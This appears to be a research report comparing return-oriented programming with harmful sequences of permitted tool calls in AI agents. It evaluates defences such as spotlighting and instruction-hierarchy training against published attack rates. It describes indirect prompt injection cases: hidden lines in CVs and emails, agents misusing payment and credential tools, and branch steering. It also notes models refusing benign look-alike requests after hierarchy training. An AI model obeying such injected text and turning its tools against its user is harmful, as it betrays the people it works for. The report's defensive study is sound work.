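# Harmful sequences of permitted tool calls in AI agents, and whether marking untrusted text prevents them

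## How agents act on text, and how memory attacks outlived the ban on injected code

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world, and reading what they return. Commercial agents manage accounts, arrange meetings and book travel. Much of what they read comes from strangers, through web pages, emails and shared documents, so an outsider can try to steer an agent by writing text that it will read. Many defences try to prevent this by marking outside text as data and training or prompting the model not to obey it.

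After engineers stopped processors from running code that attackers had slipped into a program's data, attackers built their attacks out of code the program already contained. An open question is whether agents have a similar weakness, in which a series of tool calls can do harm even though the rules allow each one.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent writes structured requests, which other software carries out, and the results go back into the conversation (Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*). *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop managed by a control program, the harness. At each step the harness gives the model its context, which is the user's request plus all tool calls so far and their results. The model then either writes the next tool call, naming a function and its arguments, or decides that the task is complete.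 If it writes a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and starts the next round.

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, the model starts with only that request and a description of its tools. It requests a list of messages, which is added to its context, and then requests the text of one message after another until it has enough to write the summary. An ordinary mail program follows steps that its developers fixed, whereas an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. This lets the agent handle an inbox nobody foresaw, but it also lets the contents of the inbox change what the agent does.

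*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, traces the weakness to the way agents hold their input. A conventional program has separate channels for different inputs, whereas an agent holds them all in a single context memory. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request, which are trusted, sit beside untrusted tool results. Separators mark the boundaries between these parts, but the model still processes them as one sequence. Text in a tool result can therefore imitate text from the user and compete with it for influence over the agent's next step.

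David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent that attack completely with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will.

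### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first researchers mostly pictured the attacker as a user trying to get around a chatbot's restrictions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks by someone outside the conversation, which they named indirect prompt injection. The outsider places instructions in content that the application is likely to retrieve, and the model reads them while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, addressed to the model that screens applications. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system.

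Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built. They also singled out email assistants as a target because these assistants read messages from anyone, have access to private data and can send mail. In the inbox example, a stranger's message enters the context as a tool result, in the same stream as the user's request. If the model treats part of the message as an instruction, its next tool call may do what the stranger wants.

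The possible harm depends on the agent's tools. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. An assistant that can only read mail and write summaries might produce a misleading summary. One that can also make payments could be made to steal money, but its designers cannot simply ban payments. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is right when the user has asked to refund someone, but theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox.

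Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' review, 20 deal with indirect injection, and 30 aim to make the system do something other than its task. To defend against such attacks, developers train models to rank instructions by source (the instruction hierarchy) or delimit and encode outside text to show where it came from (spotlighting). David C considers these methods worth using to lower the risk, but sees them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

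### From injected code to borrowed code

Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that executes arbitrary code. Long before that, attackers and defenders of computer systems were already fighting over whether data could be run as instructions.

When one part of a program written in a language such as C calls another, the program records the address at which to resume afterwards. It stores this return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds temporary data, including text that has just arrived from outside. If a programmer reserves room for a hundred characters and forgets to check the length, a longer input overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the return address. This error is called a buffer overflow. The Morris Worm exploited one in 1988 (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*),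 and Levy's *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* (1996) became one of the most famous guides to the technique. A joint alert from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still described buffer overflows as prevalent (CISA, 2025).

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides the attacker's work into two tasks: diverting the program from its normal course, and then making it do what the attacker wants. In the classic attack, the attacker did the first by using the overflow to replace the return address, and the second by placing their own machine code in the program's memory, where the new address pointed. When the current function finished, the program "returned" to the attacker's code and ran it with the program's own privileges.

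Non-executable memory, or NX, targets the second task. An operating system divides memory into pages, and NX lets it label a page as data, which the processor then refuses to run. The wider rule, written W^X ("write xor execute"), is that a page may be writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run anything an attacker manages to write. The programmer Solar Designer wrote an early version for Linux that covered only the stack, and the PaX project extended the idea to the rest of a program's memory. AMD and Intel then built support into their processors, and Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD adopted it. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) judged that enforcing the rule was practical and added little overhead, except in programs such as web browsers that generate new code as they run.

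People on both sides of the argument saw the gap early. In the notes for his Openwall patch, Solar Designer called it "by no means a complete solution" and mentioned that an attacker could point the return address at an existing library function instead. Linus Torvalds (1998), the creator of Linux, objected to the patch for this reason. He asked its supporters on the kernel mailing list what they would do once somebody published an attack that jumped into shared library code.

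That attack is return-into-libc. Libc is the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, and it contains routines that are useful to an attacker. Its pages must be executable, so NX doesn't stop the program from running them. The attacker injects no code, only addresses and arguments, which are data. With some care, the attacker can call several functions in a row.

According to Shacham, manufacturers still adopted NX because return-into-libc looked like a much weaker attack than code injection. An attacker could run one function after another, but apparently could not branch or loop. The attacker was also limited to the functions in libc, so its maintainers might have been able to remove the dangerous ones.

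Shacham showed that neither limit was real. His attack uses fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction, instead of whole functions. The attacker controls the stack, which holds the return addresses, so each fragment can lead to the next. Shacham combined fragments into "gadgets" for small jobs such as loading a value, doing arithmetic or choosing between two branches. The gadgets he found in one ordinary copy of libc were enough for arbitrary computation, so attackers could compute just as much without injecting code. He called the method return-oriented programming, or ROP.

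Deleting functions from libc does not help against this method, because it calls none of them. Many of the fragments it uses are instructions that no compiler intended. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late may find a different set of valid instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts in the wrong place can find "head" inside "the address".

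Shacham's first paper relied on properties of the x86 processor, so the method might not have worked on others. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a fuller account that Shacham wrote with Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, presented an equally general set of gadgets for SPARC, whose instructions all have the same length. It also conjectured that any sufficiently large body of code on any machine would provide such a set. Other researchers soon extended the method to ARM, PowerPC and other processors.

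They drew a lesson about a whole class of defences, not only NX. Designers had assumed that keeping malicious code out of a program also kept out malicious computation, but ROP performs malicious computation without malicious code. At the Black Hat security conference, Shacham, Buchanan and colleagues (2008) described arbitrary computation built from "known-good" code. Each instruction in such an attack passes NX's only test, which is whether it sits in an executable page. The harm comes from the selection and order of the instructions, which NX does not check.

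Roemer and colleagues credit Solar Designer and others with the reuse of existing code, which goes back to at least 1997. They also say that on most ordinary systems attackers didn't need borrowed code to perform arbitrary computation, because a short run of it could turn off the protection on a region of memory, and injected code would then run as before. Arbitrary computation made a practical difference only where nobody could turn the protection off, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine. Elsewhere, attackers could do enough damage by calling a few legitimate functions in an order the programmers never planned.

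Szekeres and colleagues argue that once an attacker has reached that stage, no policy can stop the attack, because a program has to be able to run its own valid code. Defenders have to step in earlier, for instance with control-flow integrity, which confines execution to paths fixed in advance. Some attacks remain possible even then. The PaX design document lists three levels of attack: running new code, running existing code out of its original order, and running existing code in its original order on data the attacker has chosen. Szekeres and colleagues illustrate the third with a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker who flips it gains administrator privileges while the program follows one of its normal paths. Jacobs and colleagues see the history of exploitation as moving through roughly these stages, and describe the contest as far from resolved.

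NX was still useful despite these attacks. PaX's developers complained that critics dismissed each defence by citing the attack it did not cover. A system needs NX to block injected code and a second defence to block the reuse of existing code.

### Checking a call or checking a sequence

Instruction marking is meant to keep an outsider's text from working as an instruction, roughly as NX was meant to keep injected data from running as code. Harm that comes from a combination of tool calls, each permitted when checked alone, is called harmful composition here. The question is whether it can still happen when instructions are marked, and if so, what a defence would have to control.

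A per-call check accepts or rejects each tool call based on the call and its arguments, without considering earlier calls. Let *A* be the set of calls that the check accepts. The agent can make these calls in any order and as often as it likes, so the check allows every harmful sequence made up entirely of calls in *A*. A per-call check can block such a sequence only by rejecting at least one of its calls, but then every honest task that needs that call also fails.

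Under a sequence policy, whether a call is allowed depends on the call itself, the calls made before it, and often what those calls returned. Tiffany and colleagues explain the difference with a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. The agent has to read the transaction history and send a payment, so a list of allowed tools must include both actions, which lets the agent send any amount to any account. Stricter checks on the arguments do not solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the agent has looked them up. A sequence policy can require the agent to read the history first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear there. Sapien, their system for enforcing such policies, allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could begin a permitted sequence.

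In tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks, about twice as many as lists of allowed tools did. The tests assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent's model. A bare list checks only which tool is called, so some of that gap may come from Sapien's checks on arguments rather than its use of the agent's history.

Rules over sequences can also be incomplete. *Agenra* (2026) describes another system that checks each proposed call against a policy. The paper assumes that an attacker's text can influence which operations an agent attempts, with what arguments and in what order. The system blocks calls that violate the policy, even when the agent proposes them deliberately, but it cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's author left out.

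## Where the comparison between memory attacks and agent attacks holds, and where it fails

Several security writers have used return-oriented programming to explain how an agent's permitted tool calls can combine to cause harm. They disagree about which defence the attacker gets around, which limits what the comparison can show about instruction marking.

### Who has drawn the comparison

CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, places prompt injection in a long history of systems mistaking data for commands. Its examples range from whistled tones that worked as control signals on the American telephone network to macros in office documents. CERT.at notes that operating systems can tag memory as non-executable to counter buffer overflows and that attackers used ROP to get around this, but it does not compare tools with code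 fragments. It instead compares attacks on agents to "living off the land", in which intruders use the administrative tools already on a machine rather than bringing their own malware. CERT.at expects future intruders to bring only prompts and use the victim's own agents to carry out the attack.

In May 2026, Sean Park, a threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro, explicitly compared agent attacks to memory attacks in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. He used the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which an instruction hidden in outside text causes an agent to use its approved tools against the person it works for. In his comparison, the tools are the gadgets and the attacker's prompt is the chain that links them. The article introduces a vendor's series on the threat and does not count real attacks. It reports that people downloaded a flawed database connector more than 100,000 times,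 but this figure does not show how many of those copies were attacked.

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies the idea to agents that write and run software. Security auditors usually scan these agents' tools one at a time. A tool that can read passwords but has no network access passes such a scan, as does a tool with network access but no permission to read passwords. An agent with both tools can leak the passwords, although neither tool contains malicious code. The five scanners Shah and Kathrotia tried flagged none of their 32 tools.

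The idea is slightly older than these articles. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, named ROP as the inspiration for tests in which every step looked harmless. Those tests don't show what an outsider could do through a web page or an email, because the attacker wrote the model's prompts directly.

### The parts side by side

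The parts of the two kinds of attack correspond roughly as follows.

| Part of a memory attack | Closest counterpart in an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Injected code | Instructions that an outsider places in a web page or email | The same words can be information in one task and an instruction in another |
| Executable memory | The trusted prompts, which may give orders, and the approved tools, which may act | One label covers both roles in a computer, while an agent divides them |
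| Code fragments | Approved tools | A fragment can be an accident of the program's bytes, while a tool has a name, a description and a purpose |
| The corrupted stack | The context, once it contains the attacker's text | The stack sets out the chain in advance, while the text may only state a goal |
| The hijacked program | The agent, using its owner's access | A program cannot decline to run an instruction, while a model sometimes refuses a request |

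Executable memory is the hardest part of the comparison to match. NX uses a single label to determine which bytes the processor can execute, and that label also leaves existing code available for reuse. In an agent, instruction marking determines which text the agent may treat as instructions, and the list of approved tools determines which actions it can take, so NX could correspond to either. The scanners in Shah and Kathrotia's study resemble NX because both check components individually. The scanners pass each tool on its own, and NX allows each ROP fragment because it is on an executable page.

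Other researchers treat NX as the counterpart of separating instructions from data, but they don't think agents have such a separation yet. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe research on prompt injection as an attempt to build Data Execution Prevention, Microsoft's name for NX, for language models, but say the resulting defences are not a robust boundary (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*). Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compare NX to a proposed redesign of the model in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, but they offer the analogy only as an explanation, separate from their formal proof. A table in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists W^X as the fix for buffer overflows and parameterised queries as the fix for SQL injection, but lists the fix for prompt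 injection as "open".

### What each defence tries to stop

NX takes effect only after an attacker has hijacked the program, whereas marking is meant to prevent the hijack itself. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), which proposes adding a few specially trained tokens to a model's input, counts an attack as successful if the model responds to the injected instruction. The aim is for the model to ignore all such instructions. If a defence managed this every time, Park's attacker could not begin, because return-to-tool depends on the agent obeying hidden text. His pattern is therefore possible only when marking has failed, whereas ROP can succeed even when NX works as intended.

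Marking is closer in purpose to another memory defence, the stack canary, which is a value placed next to the return address and checked before a function returns. An ordinary overflow changes this value before it reaches the address, so the program detects the damage and stops. Roemer and colleagues call this protection "orthogonal" to W^X because it guards against the hijack, and they note that attackers know ways past it.

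Perfect marking would still leave some routes to harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. The number is not an instruction, and the agent needs an account number to make the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out more generally that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Shah and Kathrotia also consider work orders that an outsider writes and a user pastes into the agent. A defence that ranks text by its source would give such an order the user's authority.

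### A fixed rule and a learned tendency

The processor checks a page's label whenever it fetches an instruction, and the bytes on a data page cannot change the result. Marking untrusted text gives the model the label as another input, and training determines how the model responds to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary", and lists "non-executable data blocks" as a research direction. Microsoft (2025) describes spotlighting as one preventive layer in its own defences, which also include fixed rules that block known methods of leaking data. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* (TrendAI) includes telling the model that retrieved content is data among measures that make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection. It relies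 mainly on controls outside the model's judgement, such as separate agents for reading and writing that can exchange only a few fixed fields.

An attacker who can keep trying may eventually get past a defence that usually works. Park asks who wins when a model refuses nine times out of ten. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would give the attacker a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that attackers can use an optimiser to search for inputs that break a probabilistic separation.

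Pant and colleagues argue that training can never turn this tendency into a guarantee. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, converts trusted and untrusted words into vectors using the same function. Suppose a detector sees only a vector and must decide which source it came from, with both sources equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

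½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Individual words must overlap, because system prompts and user messages share a vocabulary. With three models' tokenizers, Pant and colleagues found that 62–82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in user messages. For the vectors deeper inside the network, which also reflect the surrounding text, they assume some overlap.

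The rest of the argument is that developers can train a model on only finitely many examples, while an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many ways, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on other inputs. This does not prove that every model will fail. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, two models refused the harmful requests in all five attacks, though the attacks used well-known techniques. The proof also does not apply to systems that separate instructions from data by construction, or that have software outside the model authorise tool calls. Those systems are closer to NX than today's markers are.

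### Fragments and tools

An agent's tools are more like the whole library functions in a return-into-libc attack than the fragments in ROP, in that developers write tools for agents to call and document what each one does and which arguments it takes. Many ROP fragments are instruction sequences that no developer intended to create.

Developers also expect agents to combine tools. Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or send data. Ordinary programs make long series of system calls, and nobody regards this as an attack. Agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, can load "skills", which describe sequences of tool calls for reaching a goal. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. The model still chooses the calls as it works, so the same skill can lead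 to different calls in different circumstances.

Harmful chains of tool calls are harder to distinguish from harmless ones than memory attacks are from normal execution. A normal program has no reason to jump into the middle of an instruction, so a defence can forbid such jumps without breaking it, but an agent doing a harmless task may need the same tools as an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia built their benchmark around this difficulty by using the same 32 tools for harmless and harmful tasks. For example, one tool posts test statistics to a team's chat in a harmless task and sends out database credentials in a harmful one. Banning the tool would block both tasks, so a defence has to check what data is being sent.

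Pirch and colleagues find that agents isolate their tools less than operating systems isolate programs. When a user runs several programs in sequence, none can read another's memory, and results pass between them only through explicit channels. All four agents they examined put the results of successive tool calls into a shared context, where one tool's output can influence the next call. ROP fragments similarly share registers and memory. A designer could isolate tool calls by giving each its own limited context, as Pirch and colleagues recommend, but could not do the same for ROP fragments inside one running program.

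Designers can also take an ability away from an agent by removing the tool that provides it, unless another tool provides it too. Deleting functions from libc did not stop ROP, but an agent can normally call a tool only as a whole, through its published interface. The main exception is a tool that runs arbitrary commands or scripts, which coding agents often need. Shah and Kathrotia warn that software checking only tool names and arguments cannot detect what a script does once it starts, so their defence also sets limits inside the operating system.

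### Who works out the chain

A ROP attacker has to find suitable fragments in a particular program, learn their addresses and arrange the stack to match. Many systems load code at unpredictable addresses to make this harder. Software now does much of the searching and arranging. The tool *ropbot*, presented in 2026, builds one complex type of chain in 2.5 seconds on average, but the attacker still has to supply a chain that fits the target program.

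An agent can do this planning itself, so the attacker may only need to supply a goal. If a call fails, the agent can try another approach, whereas a wrong address in a ROP chain will usually crash the program. Planning ability helps the attacker as well as the user. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests of three successive Gemini models, each new model completed more of the harmful tasks than the one before.

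A model that can interpret a goal can also reject it, whereas a processor runs each fragment regardless of the chain's purpose. The newest Gemini model in those tests refused about 15% of direct high-risk requests. This gives some protection, but only when the model recognises that the purpose is harmful.

Some writers prefer to compare the model to a person who has been deceived, because it interprets what it reads. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary understood the request as an instruction to do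 what the email demanded.

David C uses "confused deputy", an older term from computer security, for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do when it reads a stranger's text. He likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing.

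### Which predictions carry over

The comparison correctly suggests that checking tools one at a time will miss harm that depends on how an agent combines them. It also suggests that once defenders fix the order of an agent's actions, attackers may change the data those actions use. In memory security, control-flow integrity still left attacks that changed a program's data while keeping it on its normal paths.

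*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the same term to agents. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a fixed plan that software made from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker alters what the agent sees so that it takes a valid but harmful branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) classifies this as a violation of data-flow integrity, since the attacker adds no new instruction. These categories closely match the history of memory attacks, but they don't independently confirm the comparison, because the researchers took them from memory security.

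Shacham's strongest result, that the code in one ordinary library is enough for arbitrary computation, does not extend to agents' tools, and none of the studies of agents proves anything similar. An agent that can only read a calendar and write a summary cannot make a payment, no matter how someone arranges its calls. Adding tools allows more combinations, but whether any of them is harmful depends on what the tools can reach. An agent with unrestricted access to a command line is an exception because that one tool already allows arbitrary computation.

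The history of NX is also a poor guide to how useful marking will be. NX remained worth having after ROP because it still reliably blocked injected code. Marking does not guarantee that models will ignore marked text, so its value depends on how often they obey it. Every ROP attack starts by hijacking the program's control flow. If models never obeyed marked text, an equivalent attack on agents would have to work without such a hijack. Only experiments on agents can show how much harm permitted tool calls can do when no outside text gives the agent an order.

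## The case for marking untrusted content

The case for marking untrusted content rests on a weakness in Park's return-to-tool attacks. However much harm the agent's tools could do in combination, the attack cannot begin unless the agent obeys hidden text.

This matters because defenders cannot easily list the harmful chains. An agent with 32 tools, the number in Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark, can make more than 33 million different sequences of five calls, before anyone counts the possible arguments. Marking needs no such list. An injected instruction causes harm only if the model obeys it, so

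P(harm from an injected instruction) ≤ P(the model obeys it)

The inequality covers every chain that an injected instruction could start, including chains that nobody has thought of. Marking also doesn't forbid any tool or combination of tools, so an assistant can still read the transaction history and send a refund when its user asks for one.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection and several related attacks to a single cause: models often gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compare this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Developers can address the problem by making the source of each part of the input obvious, or by training the model to give some sources more weight than others. Most current systems depend at least partly on such training.

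### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three variants of spotlighting, a method that changes the input. In each, the developer uses standing instructions (the system prompt) to tell the model how to recognise outside text and not to follow any instructions in it.

- **Delimiting** places a special marker before and after the outside text.
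- **Datamarking** repeats a marker all the way through the text, for example in place of every space, so that each part of a long document carries a sign of its source.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters. The model decodes the text as it works, and the encoded document looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

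Hines and colleagues tested these variants on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing text that told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, the attack succeeded in roughly 50–60% of cases. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model instead answered questions about the documents, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

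Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because the model made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

Replying with a keyword is easy to score, but it is very different from misusing tools, and the agents this report covers do much more than summarise. The attacks were also variations on one simple idea, and nobody adapted them to the defence. An attack counted as a failure if the model mentioned the keyword but also wrote a proper summary.

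The researchers advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing it. For a five-character marker drawn from a set of 30, that is about 1 in 24 million. A random marker makes the label very hard to forge, but it does not ensure that the model will disregard labelled text.

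Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting works. They compared it to old telephone networks, which callers could control by whistling. Sending control tones and voices at different frequencies kept ordinary speech from triggering the controls by accident, but did not stop deliberate imitation. A similar accident happens when an agent carries out instructions meant for a document's human readers. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same with the language models of the time.

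### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead. They ranked the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the instructions above it. A car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, for instance, but should not become a gardening assistant. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one and carry on, or refuse if it cannot continue.

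They needed training examples of both kinds. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.

For conflicting instructions, the correct answer was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Wallace and colleagues built the examples of indirect injection as follows:

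1. They took existing examples in which a model browsed the web and answered a question properly.
2. They trained a second model, the red-teamer, to insert instructions into the search results. Reinforcement learning rewarded the red-teamer when its text confused the original model.
3. They trained the model they wanted to protect to give the original answer, as though the inserted text were absent.

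In some tasks, such as translation, a model should never follow instructions in the text. For these tasks, the researchers warned a model to treat any such instructions as data, and collected its answers. GPT-4 checked the answers, and the researchers discarded those in which the model had followed the injected instructions. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that it would learn to behave as if the warning were always there.

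The group applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% across the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack held out of the training data, including injections through tools other than web browsing. A system message that spelled out the hierarchy, without the training, worked far less well. Hines and colleagues had also found that a warning alone had little effect on the same family of models.

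The trained model followed compatible instructions nearly as often as before. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks or to probe the system message, sometimes refusing them. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

One simplification in the training is harder to fix with more data. The researchers treated every instruction in a tool result as one to ignore, but some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the manual is a tool result that the agent needs to follow. Wallace and colleagues' own examples of compatible instructions include a web page with directions on where to click for a basketball score. The model cannot decide such cases from the source of the text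 alone, so it also has to judge what the user's request covers.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels, which gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict, compared with three pairs in a three-level hierarchy. According to the paper, no earlier published method trained more than three or four levels or penalised serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

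A ranking also depends on software outside the model to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers train models to give privileged text more influence, so text wrongly labelled as privileged gains influence too. A labelling error can therefore do more harm when the model follows the ranking more closely.

### How often current models obey injected instructions

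Developers now publish attack success rates when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. Participants in a competition looked for attacks that would make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or make unintended payments. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

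Without added safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

In this benchmark, an attack succeeds when an injected instruction leads the agent to do the intended harm. The success rate is therefore an upper limit on how often these particular attacks could have started a successful chain of calls. It does not separate harm done through a sequence of calls from harm done in a single call, and it excludes harm that needs no injected instruction.

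OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which resembles the red-teamer of 2024. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injection attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. When users tried to override higher-ranked instructions directly, 99.99% of attacks failed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar gap for an earlier OpenAI model, which resisted direct attacks better than those arriving through tools and outside content.

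GPT-6 Astra also took a Gray Swan test, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. That is about four times Opus 5's rate, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and tested a version of the model with safeguards enabled. Even the same model can score quite differently depending on the test. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% in OpenAI's document and 20.0% in Anthropic's.

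These results date from July and September 2026. Newer models have come out since, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Resistance has not improved steadily from one model to the next, so the older figures do not reliably predict how the newer models perform.

### Separating the model from its safeguards

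The most striking result in the Opus 5 card comes from web browsing, where professional testers attacked the model ten times in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from this result. But during these tests, the model was protected by additional safeguards that Anthropic calls auto mode. Probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

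Without auto mode, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and attackers got through at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Turning auto mode on reduced the number of scenarios in which attackers got through from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5 and from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8. Since auto mode brought such different models to almost the same result, Opus 5's zero with auto mode on is weak evidence of how well the model itself resists injection. Part of the reduction also comes from a classifier that checks the agent's actions, which is a different kind of defence from marking.

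Probes alone had a smaller effect. In a coding test, they lowered the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios breached from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%. The design of the safeguards also matters. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with the older Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with an improved set.

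Even a result for the model alone does not isolate the effect of marking, because Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in many ways, any of which might help it resist attacks. Wallace and colleagues could credit their gains to the hierarchy examples because they compared two models that differed mainly in those examples. The system cards compare finished products, so they show how well a model resists injection without identifying the cause.

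### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The calculation for Park's model that refuses nine times out of ten also works for other success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, this gives 3.0%, whereas Anthropic measured 2.0% for Opus 5. Rounding explains only some of the difference, because a published rate of 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% over 15 attempts.

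A more likely reason is that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The published rate is an average over scenarios, and some may be much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely safe, and that each attempt at the remaining one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average for a single attempt would still be 0.2%. Fifteen attempts would breach the weak scenario 58% of the time, for an average of 2.1% across all 28. The true pattern is probably less extreme, but an uneven spread still lowers the average success rate for repeated attempts.

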